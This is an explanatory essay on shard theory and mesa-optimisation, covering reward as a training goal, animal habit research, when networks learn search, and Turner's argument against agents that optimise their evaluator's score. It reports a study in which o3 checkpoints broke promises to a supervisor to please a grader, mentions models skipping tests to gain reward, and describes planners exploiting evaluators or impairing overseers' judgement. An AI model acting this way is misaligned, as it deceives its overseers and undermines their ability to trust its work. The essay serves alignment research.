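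Turner accepted that reward can become a goal. A feature such as "this will bring reward" can gain weight like any other if it is active when a reward arrives. If somebody eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, that thought gets some of the credit. He expected people and AI systems to pick up some influences of this kind, but thought these would usually be weaker than those about pizza or rubbish.

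Turner argued that training selects for everything that reliably accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for aiming at reward. He was answering the objection that training selects for policies that earn a lot of reward, and that a policy that aims at reward should earn the most. For example, if the rewarded goal is the only red object in every maze, selection cannot favour seeking reward over seeking red objects. He added that evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who care above all about reproducing.

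This answer is convincing for an agent trained only on mazes, but less so for one trained on many kinds of task. Cheese accompanies reward in a maze but not in writing sonnets or fixing software. As the range of tasks grows, fewer features are present every time the agent is rewarded, but reward itself always is. Turner acknowledged in the essay that a broad range of tasks might strengthen reward-related computations for this reason, though he added that it would strengthen more specific ones too.

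The choice of algorithm also matters. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted for other researchers, reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's conclusion, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do make reward the target. The clearest cases are agents that learn to predict reward and then search for the actions with the highest predicted reward. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, as in the two-action example.

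Turner's button example depends on the AI having no concept of reward until late in training. He later said he had missed the difficulty that language models raise for this assumption. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so the relevant features may be active from the first update.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much such features steer behaviour. They took checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader (the automated process that scores the model's outputs) rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.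 The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

Copies of a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers put this information in training documents because a model that read it in a prompt might recognise a test. They also tested whether the models sided with the grader or with other authorities on coding style. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

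If Turner's claim is read to mean that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to what its grader rewards, these results count against it. With the reversed documents, the late checkpoint also made a choice much like the one in his definition: it usually kept its promise and left the task unfinished, which it had learned the grader rewards. This does not show that reward had become its goal. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more salient, and they say their measure does not distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else. The measure also does not show whether the model searches over plans. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on heuristics about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training environments, which is how a shard would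 behave.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) warns against inferring reward-seeking from cheating. A model might always mark difficult software tests to be skipped because doing so was once rewarded, without representing a grader. That habit would be a simple context-triggered subroutine.

### Habits and goal-directed actions in animals

Psychologists studied a similar distinction in animals long before researchers trained neural networks on mazes. Edward Thorndike proposed that reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so that the situation evokes the response directly. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions lead to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that only Tolman's theory predicts that an animal will act less as soon as it no longer wants the outcome.

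Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this prediction in the early 1980s with a method called outcome devaluation. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the standard procedure. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters give some of the rats pellets together with an injection that makes them ill, while a control group gets the pellets and the injection on separate days. All the rats then return to the lever, which no longer produces anything. If pellets still came, the rats could learn during the test that pressing leads to something unpleasant, and the test would no longer measure what they knew beforehand.

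Psychologists call a rat's behaviour goal-directed when its pressing depends on the pellet it expects. Such a rat presses less than the controls, while a rat with a habit carries on pressing even though it would refuse the pellet if offered it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* used a gentler version of the test, in which each mouse first filled up on either the flavour of drink it had been earning or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had been earning.

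The same animal can move from one mechanism to the other. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found that devaluing a reward reduces responding after moderate training but not after overtraining. Repetition doesn't fully explain this shift. In Bouton's laboratory, rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after about 1,054 rewarded presses, whereas around 360 can produce a habit when pellets can be earned at any time. The rats formed a habit if every tone brought at least one pellet, but not if only half the tones did. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. But when the signal was the lever sliding into the box, rats formed habits under both arrangements.

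Bouton also found that habits depend more on context than goal-directed actions do. A habit weakens when the rat moves to a different box, and goal-directed control can return. He concludes that habit learning suppresses the older, goal-directed mechanism without erasing it. This fits Pope and Turner's view that influences are strongest in the situations that formed them. It also suggests that testing a trained network in only one setting may not reveal all of its mechanisms.

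Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, restated the distinction in reinforcement learning terms. A model-free system stores a value for each action, learned from past rewards, and uses it when the situation recurs. A model-based system predicts what each action would lead to and evaluates that result when choosing. If a pellet becomes disgusting, the model-based system can change its choice at once, but the model-free system's stored value for pressing stays high until new experience lowers it. Kool (2018) notes that the model-based system's flexibility requires time and computation.

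Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever system is less uncertain, habit or prediction. Early in training, the habit system's stored values rest on little experience, so prediction is more reliable. After long training, the stored values become reliable and habit takes over. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* treats reproducing this shift as a key test for later models of how the two systems share control.

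The devaluation test also applies to the cheese grid. If an experimenter could make agent B's evaluator give cheese a low score, B would immediately stop going to it. Agent A would keep stepping toward any cheese within three squares until further training changed its rules. But passing the test is weaker evidence of search than finding the search itself, because a rat can predict one outcome and decline to press without comparing several courses of action.

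The animal categories don't exactly match shards either, because psychologists classify behaviour by mechanism, while Pope and Turner group computations by the rewards that formed them. The reflex to grab a juice pouch and a plan to fetch one from the kitchen therefore belong to the same juice-shard, even though a child who had been made ill by juice might drop the plan and still reach for a pouch on the table.

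### Criticisms and replies

Several critics have complained that little in shard theory is new. Work on conditioning had already described situations that evoke rewarded responses, and earlier writers had modelled the mind as many competing parts. Reinforcement-learning researchers already had the related idea of an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. An option consists of the set of situations in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. On the cheese grid, "walk left along the wall until there is a gap" would be an option. A higher-level policy usually picks one option at a time, whereas several shards can influence the same decision.

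Supporters have replied that arriving independently at something neuroscientists already believed makes the theory more credible. That is a fair point, but the new vocabulary makes it harder for readers who know only the word "shard" to find decades of experiments on habits, and for psychologists to see what the theory adds. The theory's more distinctive contribution is the proposal that AI developers should treat reward as a tool for shaping values rather than as a statement of the goal.

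The lack of mathematics is a more serious weakness. The 2022 posts neither define a shard precisely nor give a procedure for identifying the shards in a given network. Turner argues that the theory still rules things out, because nobody can invoke a shard to explain a behaviour without a history of reinforcement that would have produced it. The two-action example shows that this constraint is limited, since after one reward for approaching nearby cheese, the theory is compatible with either a 0.50 or a 0.62 chance of approaching distant cheese. Predicting which one to expect requires knowing which features are active. Researchers have since looked for such features in a network that solves mazes.

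Pope and Turner are also optimistic that developers could learn to predict which values a given sequence of rewards will produce. The ten Pythia runs give some reason for doubt, because the models differed internally even though only the random seed changed. However, those runs did not involve values.

A third criticism concerns genetics. Pope and Turner argue that the genome cannot directly make people fear death, because the brain is largely self-taught and the genome cannot specify in advance where in it the concept of death will form. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prevent genes from building a spine or a retina, and they point to twin studies. A 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 human traits found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation between people. The estimate for political values is around 40%.

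Turner replies that heritability does not show how a trait develops. Mathematical ability is heritable too, and evolution is unlikely to have encoded algebra in the genome. Genes could affect values indirectly by altering how quickly certain brain regions learn or how they are wired at the start. This seems right, and behavioural geneticists themselves say that their methods explain differences between people, not the mechanism behind a trait. But growing up in the same family usually has very little effect on such traits, which is harder to reconcile with shard theory. If childhood rewards shape values, one might expect a shared upbringing to make siblings more alike than it does, unless the rewards that matter differ greatly between children in the same home.

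Artificial networks have no genome, and developers commonly start them from random weights, so the first assumption is more likely to hold for them than for people. The genetic evidence mainly affects how much researchers can learn about AI from the human case.

Shard theory also explains little about deliberation. People can reason their way to a new rule and follow it in a situation unlike any in which they were rewarded, and they base much of their long-term planning on other people's advice and example. Pope and Turner's account allows for both, since the world model learns from everything a person sees and hears, and shards can act through a planner. But they do not specify how the planner works or how several active shards combine to produce one coherent plan.

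## Which of the two training is likely to produce

Pope and Turner also do not say what in training would produce a planner. Hubinger and colleagues had tried to work out when training would produce search rather than only heuristics. The two main reasons they gave to expect search were that it copes well with varied environments and that it stores a complicated policy compactly. Their 2019 argument was only theoretical, because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Researchers have since trained small networks on problems that have both a general method and a shortcut, and examined which one the networks learned.

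### Varied environments

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking one route out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. They suppose that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits, which can come from training, as it tunes the network's rules, or from search the network does when it acts. In tic-tac-toe, simple rules give perfect play, so search adds nothing. In chess and Go, the best programs of 2019 used a tree search that programmers had written by hand.

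Tuning has to cover every situation the agent might meet, whereas a search works only on the situation at hand. The paper turns this difference into a toy model, in which training arrives at the value of *x* that maximises

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Here *N* is the number of situations, or instances, that each need their own policy. *P* is the total optimisation that training applies, in bits, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained network contributes *x* bits by searching in each instance, and *f*(*x*) is the optimisation needed to produce a network that can search that well, so it cannot exceed *P*. The remainder, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning and is spread across all *N* instances.

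The paper doesn't specify *f*. For illustration, let *P* = 1000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², so that each additional bit of search adds more to *f* than the last. The sum is largest where its derivative, 1 − 2*x*/*N*, is zero, at *x* = *N*/2.

| Instances, *N* | Best *x* | Tuning per instance | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 30 | 15 | 25.8 | 40.8 | 33.3 |
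| 60 | 30 | 1.7 | 31.7 | 16.7 |

A network that never searches does almost as well as the best network with 10 instances, but gets about half as many bits with 60. Beyond about 63 instances, the whole training budget goes into search and *x* stays at 31.6.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every instance needs a completely different policy. Suppose the 60 instances are mazes that fall into ten groups, and one set of rules works throughout each group. Tuning is then divided among 10 cases instead of 60, and the best *x* drops from 30 to 5. Hubinger and colleagues admit that *N* is vague, since an environment can have the same broad features everywhere but completely random details. Their argument depends on whether one rule can serve many situations, and even situations that look very different may share a rule.

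They also assume that *f* does not depend on *N*, because they take optimisation to be much the same algorithm wherever it runs. That is plausible for the part of a search that compares options. But a search also has to predict what each option leads to, and an agent that meets 60 kinds of obstacle may have to learn 60 kinds of prediction. If *f* rises in proportion to *N*, so that *f*(*x*) = *Nx*²/10, the best *x* is 5 at any *N* up to 400. With 60 instances the total is 19.2, still better than 16.7, but greater diversity no longer increases the best amount of search. The original assumption fits better for mazes that have different layouts but the same rules of movement, because one way of predicting moves works in all of them.

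The toy model also doesn't show that training can reach the best final state through small improvements. Choosing *f*(*x*) = *x*² hides this difficulty because it lets training acquire search gradually. If a half-built search were useless and any working one required an extra 400 bits, the best *x* would be zero until *N* reached 40, where it would jump to 20.

Experiments on memorisation support the idea that diverse training favours general methods. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tasks such as predicting draws from an urn of coloured balls. A network can memorise the urns used in training and work out which one it faces, or it can estimate the mix from the colours drawn so far, which works for any urn. The networks memorised when there were few urns and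 used the general method when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain the switch with a formula for the log-odds that a network memorises, which in simplified form is

γ*T*^(1−α) Δ*L* − *C*.

*T* is the number of training steps, Δ*L* is how much better memorising predicts the training data, *C* is a penalty for the greater complexity of memorising, and α and γ are constants fitted to the results. The first term grows with training and the second does not, so longer training favours memorising unless Δ*L* is very small. Wider networks also memorised more, as if the penalty for complexity were smaller for them. Neither method searches over plans, but the results suggest that larger networks and longer training do not by themselves favour general methods.

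*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the time before a network abandons one such general method increases without limit as the number of training tasks approaches about 7,000. Researchers disagree about why diversity has this effect. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that largely independent parts of their small transformer memorised and generalised, and that the outcome depended on how fast each part learned. If so, diversity can favour a general method even when the network has plenty of room to memorise, and not only when it runs out of room, as one might expect.

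### Search as a compressed policy

The compression argument assumes that training favours policies with short descriptions, and that a search procedure has a shorter description than the policy it generates. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with an agent trained on a single long maze. Listing 10,000 turns, with four options at each, takes 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes. A program that finds a route through any maze can be shorter than that. If the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough, training on one maze could therefore produce an agent that solves any maze. A network trained to label random noise could not be compressed this way, because noise has no structure to exploit.

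John Wentworth defends the first premise by counting the weight settings that produce each policy. If a policy depends on only a few weights, the rest can take any value, so a larger share of possible settings produces it. For example, if each weight is either 0 or 1, one setting in 2²⁰ (about a million) produces a policy that requires particular values for 20 weights. Only one in 2⁴⁰ produces a policy that requires particular values for 40, so training that starts at a random point is much less likely to find it.

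This reasoning compares one simple policy with one complex policy, but complex policies that do the job may far outnumber simple ones. If 2³⁰ policies each fix 40 weights and all perform well, together they occupy one in 2¹⁰ of the possible weight settings. Training would then be about a thousand times more likely to find one of them than the simple policy. The discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* contains a similar counterexample, in which the model is a square matrix. Matrices that can't be inverted are in a sense simpler, and each of their behaviours takes up more of the weight space than any one invertible matrix does, but a random matrix is almost certain to be invertible.

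There is good evidence that networks favour some kind of simplicity. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports no function that was both highly probable and highly complex, with complexity estimated by a compression algorithm. But according to a commentary from the University of Oxford, the precise form of this bias had remained unclear. *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning works by finding simple algorithms built from reusable parts. This is close to what the compression argument needs, but the paper presents it as a hypothesis. If the bias favours small weights instead, as Ivan Vendrov believes, it need not favour short programs.

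Wentworth also argues that a retargetable search saves space, because one stored procedure can plan both a whole journey and each of its stages. This saves space only if a network can use the same weights more than once.

### A fixed budget of computation

Vendrov objects that description length ignores how long a program takes to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it is in order. It is probably one of the shortest sorting programs, but sorting ten items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Human programmers like short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. With gradient descent, by contrast, the designers fix the amount of computation and memory in advance, and training adjusts the weights to perform as well as possible within those limits.

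Vendrov describes a network that can run at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. It can therefore perform at most 5 billion operations. The cheese grid has about 17 billion sequences of 17 moves, so checking them all would take more than three times that many operations, even at one operation per sequence. Any computation the network uses to compare options is also unavailable for better rules for choosing one. Vendrov thinks training may well produce a diffuse collection of heuristics instead. He suggests AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, as an example of skill without search, although this is a guess about its internals.

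This argument is strong against listing every plan but weaker against efficient search. A search that spreads outward through the 7×7 grid needs at most 48 rounds, so it could fit into 50 steps if each round took one step. Wentworth's reply to Vendrov relies on such savings, which he expects to come from estimating distances and solving subproblems, though the two also disagree about what counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues accept the underlying trade-off, since they expect a penalty on description length to favour mesa-optimisers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them.

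Vendrov makes an exception for environments with few exploitable regularities, such as mazes with randomised layouts. If no shortcut works, a network loses little by using its limited capacity for search, and a preference for simplicity could determine which of the two mechanisms training produces.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, show how a limit on computation can determine what training produces. Their networks are given a graph, which is a set of points with links between some of them, and must identify which pairs of points are connected by a path. The general method follows links outward. If *A* is a table with a 1 for each linked pair and for each point paired with itself, the entries of *A*^*k* count the walks of *k* steps between points, so an entry above zero means the two points are connected. A shortcut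 is to classify two points as connected if both have many links, which is usually right in random graphs.

Ye and colleagues proved that, in a simplified transformer with *L* layers and no negative weights, the general method works only up to a distance of 3^*L* links. According to their analysis, training on graphs within this limit strengthens the general method, while training on connected graphs that exceed it strengthens the shortcut, because the network has no other way to get distant pairs right.

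The same pattern appeared in standard transformers. A two-layer network trained on random graphs of 20 points did almost perfectly on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, it almost never got every pair right, even though no path was longer than the nine links that two layers can cover. When trained only on graphs within the nine-link limit, the network also solved the chains. A one-layer network trained only on graphs well below its limit also did worse, because what it learned did not extend to longer paths.

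These experiments compare heuristics with algorithms rather than with search over plans, but they qualify the diversity argument. Adding harder cases favors a general method only if the network has enough computation to solve them; otherwise, the network learns to guess.

Success on a layout with regularities that an agent can exploit is also poor evidence of search. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers did almost perfectly on grids but failed to generalise on separate chains. A suggested explanation is that a network can represent each point of a grid by a few coordinates and infer connections from them. If so, it can answer without following any path, much as an agent on an open grid can step toward the cheese without comparing routes.

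### Getting there by small steps

Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm reachable if gradient descent can get to it through small changes, nearly all of which improve performance. Search may be hard to reach because its parts are of little use without each other. For example, an evaluator needs predictions to score, and predictions of distant outcomes don't help an agent that never compares them.

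*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this difficulty with star-shaped graphs. Several branches of equal length lead from a centre, and the model has to name the first point on the branch that ends at a given target. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace a whole branch. It did so in a single pass through the network, without writing down intermediate steps, and it was trained only on whether its final answer was right.

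A small transformer trained from scratch learned to look three steps ahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five steps, and GPT-5.4 managed seven when given a few solved examples in its prompt. Language models that Xu and colleagues trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight. Such networks could evidently carry out the longer computation, but when trained only on long problems they had no partial successes to learn from.

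Including easier problems can supply the missing steps. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes networks trained to name the next point on a route to a goal in a one-way graph. In simple random graphs, the goal is nearly always one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did badly when it was five steps away. Another network was trained on problems that spread the distances evenly up to 20 steps and made shortcuts useless, and it was almost perfect across that range. A network trained the same way but only on distances up to 12 managed 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

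The researchers found that the successful networks worked on every point in the graph at once, rather than trying routes one by one. For each point, a layer combined sets of reachable points from the layer before, so the range could grow exponentially with the number of layers. Learning became harder as the graphs grew, and adding parameters did not fix this.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* that reward alone can teach a simplified transformer to search if training starts with small problems. The agent moves through a branching tree that it can't see as a whole and receives a reward only at a hidden goal. One attention head tracks which branches the agent has tried from the current point, and another detects dead ends and makes the agent turn back. Training on trees one level deep teaches the agent to avoid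 repeating branches and to leave dead ends. Training on trees two levels deep teaches it to turn back once it has exhausted a branch, and the resulting method works on deeper trees too.

The proof shows that gradient descent can reach a search procedure, but it covers only a network whose designers had already given it a suitable structure. The agent also explores by moving, using its history as memory. It is more like a person who walks through a maze and backtracks than like agent B, which compares routes before taking a step.

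### Shared weights, memory and the genome

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, and information passes through the layers once. *Searching for Search* points out that this can weaken the compression argument. If a search needs an evaluator at five stages of the computation, the network has to learn five evaluators, so a program that would be short in an ordinary programming language may have a long description in a transformer's weights.

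*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this limitation by comparing ordinary transformers with looped ones, which send their output back through the same layers. Answering "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" takes two look-ups, first John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. If an ordinary transformer has stored the second fact only in its early layers, it can't retrieve that fact after finding Lennon. The researchers trained networks on 40,000 invented facts and many two-step questions, but left 5% of the facts out of those questions. An eight-layer transformer never learned to combine the omitted facts, but a four-layer network that ran twice, using the same amount of computation, did.

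Sharing weights across loops lets a network repeat one operation but doesn't force it to. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained looped transformers to follow eight links in a graph. In some runs of the same model, the predicted position advanced one link per loop, and in others two. They then froze the layers and learned a small transformation of the activations entering one additional loop. With one version of the transformation, the loop advanced exactly one link 99.6% of the time, up from 48.2%. With another, the same layers advanced two links 98.2% of the time. The incoming activations determine which computation the shared weights perform, so a looped network could also use its loops for context-triggered subroutines.

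*Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites a direct comparison in which models with shared weights did better than ordinary ones with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary ones with the same amount of computation. This is consistent with both the compression argument, which is about saving parameters, and Vendrov's, which is about saving computation. Vendrov's argument is more relevant to a developer who can use many parameters but little computation per answer.

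Looping also helps with problems whose steps must be done in order. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) cites theoretical results that a fixed-depth transformer can't handle inherently sequential computations, whereas a looped one can run for more steps when the problem requires it. Hubinger and colleagues expect memory between actions to favour search also, because a network that stores intermediate results can continue a calculation at the next time step instead of having to finish it before each move.

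Human planning is only weak evidence that training will produce search in neural networks. People who expect search often point out that evolution produced humans, who clearly plan. But evolution acts on DNA, and a genome is far too short to specify every connection in a brain. Vendrov thinks this genomic bottleneck selected for short descriptions in a way that gradient descent, which sets each weight directly, does not. A commenter replied that humans plan because planning is useful, with or without a bottleneck. The reply is fair, but usefulness alone doesn't show that gradient descent can find search or fit it into a fixed computation.

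### Predictions about architecture and task

Training is most likely to produce search when the network can reuse its weights, keeps a memory between actions, and trains on many new layouts of one kind of problem. The rules for predicting results should stay the same across layouts, and no simple rule of thumb should work in most layouts. The problems should also range from easy to hard without exceeding what the network can compute. Sharing weights without adding computation may not be enough, and extra layers with separate weights would still have to learn each repeated step separately.

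Context-triggered subroutines are most likely in a network that acts after one short pass and trains in a few similar environments. They are also likely when good moves are easy to recognise from local cues, or when most training problems are too hard to solve by looking ahead. A network also gains less from learning to search if programmers have already built a search into the system. Training on human behaviour may instead favour search over plans, since Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to model how people pursue goals could reuse that ability to pursue its own.

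The compression and budget arguments lead to different predictions for a very large network trained on one long maze. If training mainly favours short descriptions, the network should learn a procedure that also solves other mazes. If training mainly favours performance within a fixed amount of computation, the network should memorise the turns, since it has ample room to store them and looking up a turn takes less computation than working it out. The second outcome seems more likely, because wider networks memorised more in the urn experiments.

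In most environments between these extremes, training would probably produce a mixture. Even in the toy model, the best network with 30 instances gets 15 bits from search and 25.8 from tuning. A network might look ahead a few steps and use learned rules to choose which options to consider or to judge where they lead. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a network that pushes boxes, but left the roles of architecture and environment to future work.

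## How values could enter planning: bids from subroutines or scores from an evaluator

An agent that can predict different futures still needs something to determine which one it will try to bring about. Turner expects capable agents to plan, so his dispute with other alignment researchers is about what steers the planning. Shards might steer it by influencing which plans the agent thinks of and which it keeps. Alternatively, the agent might search for the plan that its evaluator scores highest.

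### How each design arrives at a plan

In 2022 Turner wrote a detailed and openly speculative story about how shards could steer planning. A boy who values hard work arrives at school, where his friends start talking about the video game Fortnite. His world model predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game during maths. This prediction activates his hard-work shard, which weighs against staying. His planning machinery traces the predicted daydreaming to the conversation and generates a plan to leave. The shard weighs in favour of that plan, so he asks a friend about problem 3 of the homework and walks off.

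An active shard "bids" for or against a plan by making the planner more likely to develop some thoughts and drop others. Pope and Turner liken this to greedy heuristic search, which takes a step that looks good now instead of comparing complete plans, so the boy never lists the ways he could spend the morning.

Turner also sketched a program for an agent that makes diamonds. It begins with a plan to do nothing and predicts the consequences. A generative model, shaped by the agent's past experience, then suggests five changes to the plan. If *V*(*p*) is how strongly the diamond shard favours the predicted results of plan *p*, the agent replaces *p* with a suggestion *p*′ as soon as it finds one for which

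*V*(*p*′) > *V*(*p*).

It asks for more suggestions until none is an improvement, and then acts. A planner of the other kind returns

*p*\* = argmax *E*(*p*), for *p* in *P*,

which means the plan with the highest score from evaluator *E* in the whole set *P*. Agent B works this way on the cheese grid.

Suppose the diamond agent's current plan rates 10 and the five suggestions rate 8, 12, 15, 9 and 11. The agent adopts the plan rated 12 and continues from there. An agent that evaluated every possible plan would also consider covering its own camera with a photograph of diamonds, and it would choose that plan if its evaluator rated it 1,000. Both agents use numerical scores, so the scores alone don't distinguish the two designs.

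### Turner's argument against grader-optimisation

Turner calls an agent a grader-optimiser if its main aim is a high output from its evaluator, which he calls the grader. In several essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, he objected to such agents and to designs that search all possible plans for the one that maximises a fixed scoring function. Either kind of agent is likely to find plans that its evaluator mistakenly scores far too high.

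Turner gives the example of a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school. She can make him value hard work and good behaviour, or she can make him want plans that she would evaluate as hard-working and well-behaved. At first the choice makes no difference. But the son who wants high evaluations chooses plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and as he gets cleverer he finds its flaws. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so plans that involve time near the teacher score slightly too high. Much later, he discovers that drawing certain symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head makes the model return a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The son who values hard work has no reason to look for such a plan, because it involves no hard work.

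The same problem arises for developers who want an AI to make diamonds. Its evaluator might count the diamonds that a model predicts will exist in 100 years, but a plan may score highest because of an error in the model or in the definition of a diamond. A more careful evaluator might simulate people who think about each plan for 5,000 years. But with so many possible plans, some could contain a sequence that impairs those people's judgement and makes them give a huge score. Using the agent's own diamond shard as the evaluator doesn't help if the agent then searches for whatever activates the shard most, since that may not be a diamond.

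Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator that is secure against a planner as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator were somewhat smarter than the planner. He accepted an exception that Evan Hubinger had pointed out. An evaluator that gives a score of 1 to a few listed plans and 0 to everything else can't be exploited, but it is useful only to people who already know which plan they want.

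His argument builds on the optimiser's curse. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated, and the overestimate grows as it compares more options. A simple model shows how much this matters. Each plan's score is its true value plus the evaluator's error, and the two are independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that one plan in a million exploits the evaluator and receives an enormous score whatever its true value.

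| Plans compared | Winner's average score, ordinary errors only | Winner's average true value, ordinary errors only | Chance of meeting a plan that exploits the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 63% |

With ordinary errors, half the winning plan's score is error, but its true value still rises as the search widens, so more search is worthwhile despite the curse. Turner's conclusion depends on there being plans that the evaluator misjudges enormously, as in the last column. Agent B can safely compare all 16.8 million sequences of 12 moves because none of them can corrupt a count of steps to the cheese. A plan in the real world can affect cameras, people and computers, so a similar guarantee is much harder to obtain.

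An agent can use an evaluator to choose between plans without being a grader-optimiser. Turner's example is a man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun. His goal is a good day with his brother, and the evaluation helps him choose how to spend it. He would be a grader-optimiser if his only goal in life were to find and carry out the plan that he would rate as most fun. Turner added a note in December 2022 to make this distinction explicit, because readers had thought the term meant any optimisation that includes an evaluator. The argument also doesn't apply to evaluators that developers use to assign rewards in training, since those scores can shape an agent that doesn't aim for high scores.

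### Objections and replies

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, agreed that a planner can exploit its evaluator but argued that values carry a similar risk. A capable AI selects strongly among plans, and strong selection for a slightly wrong target can end badly whether the target is an evaluation or a value. The mother might accidentally raise a son who values *challenging* work and takes harder and harder courses as his grades fall. A developer might mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward the diamond agent for making the pictures. Or the rewards might strengthen the thought "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the agent might eventually fill the universe with clear quartz.

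Turner replied that values don't need to be perfect. A fondness for sweets may consist of thousands of subshards, and someone who lost the one that makes them salivate at the word "candy" would still like sweets. Shah answered that he was worried about wrong subshards, not missing ones. In Turner's account, shards use the planner to optimise the world, so a wrong shard would do the same. Shah is right. Redundancy protects a value from small omissions, but the quartz-making agent competently pursues something its developers never wanted.

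In a related point, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that if an agent's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, a plan that looks to the programmer like exploiting a loophole is an excellent way to make diamonds by the agent's standards. Turner's description seems to remove this conflict between agent and programmer only because it leaves the programmer out. Byrnes also thought that Turner was really objecting to simple evaluators that never change. An evaluator that compared each plan with a billion graded patterns and averaged the results could lose a few patterns without much harm, just as a shard can lose subshards. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing.

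Turner's argument still identifies an extra way to fail, because an agent that aims for high evaluations needs both the intended motivation and an evaluator that no plan it thinks of can exploit, while an agent that values diamonds needs only the motivation. Shah accepted this, but not that instilling values is therefore the more promising approach. If overseers can't tell a photograph from a diamond, they will give wrong rewards in training as well as wrong evaluations afterwards. Better oversight would help with both problems, so solving one may largely solve the other.

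Shah also asked what makes an agent a grader-optimiser. Turner's diamond program seemed to him to qualify, since its loop exists to find changes that raise the diamond shard's output. Turner compared the loop to gradient descent, which reduces error locally but does not reliably find the lowest possible error. He admitted that he had no satisfactory definition. In his best attempt, a grader-optimiser plans around how its evaluator would rate a plan, while other agents just use an evaluation to rank a plan higher or lower.

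Turner then placed more emphasis on where the plans come from. An agent rewarded for making diamonds has a generative model that has learned to generate plans about diamonds, whereas one rewarded for high evaluations has learned to generate plans such as studying how the evaluator works. Shah replied that the difference in safety would then depend on the history of training, which Turner's argument about motivation had set aside. This is a fair criticism of the original essays, but Turner's amended account is easier to investigate. Researchers could check whether the plans a network generates concern diamonds or the network's own evaluations, without first defining a grader-optimiser.

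Another commenter wondered whether a wide enough search would erase the distinction, since the more plans people consider, the more likely they are to find both an unusually good one and one that exploits their judgement. Turner answered that the search would still be a means to something else. A person who searches widely for a good career would not want to be given the plan they would rate highest out of all possible plans, except perhaps as a curiosity, whereas a grader-optimiser would.

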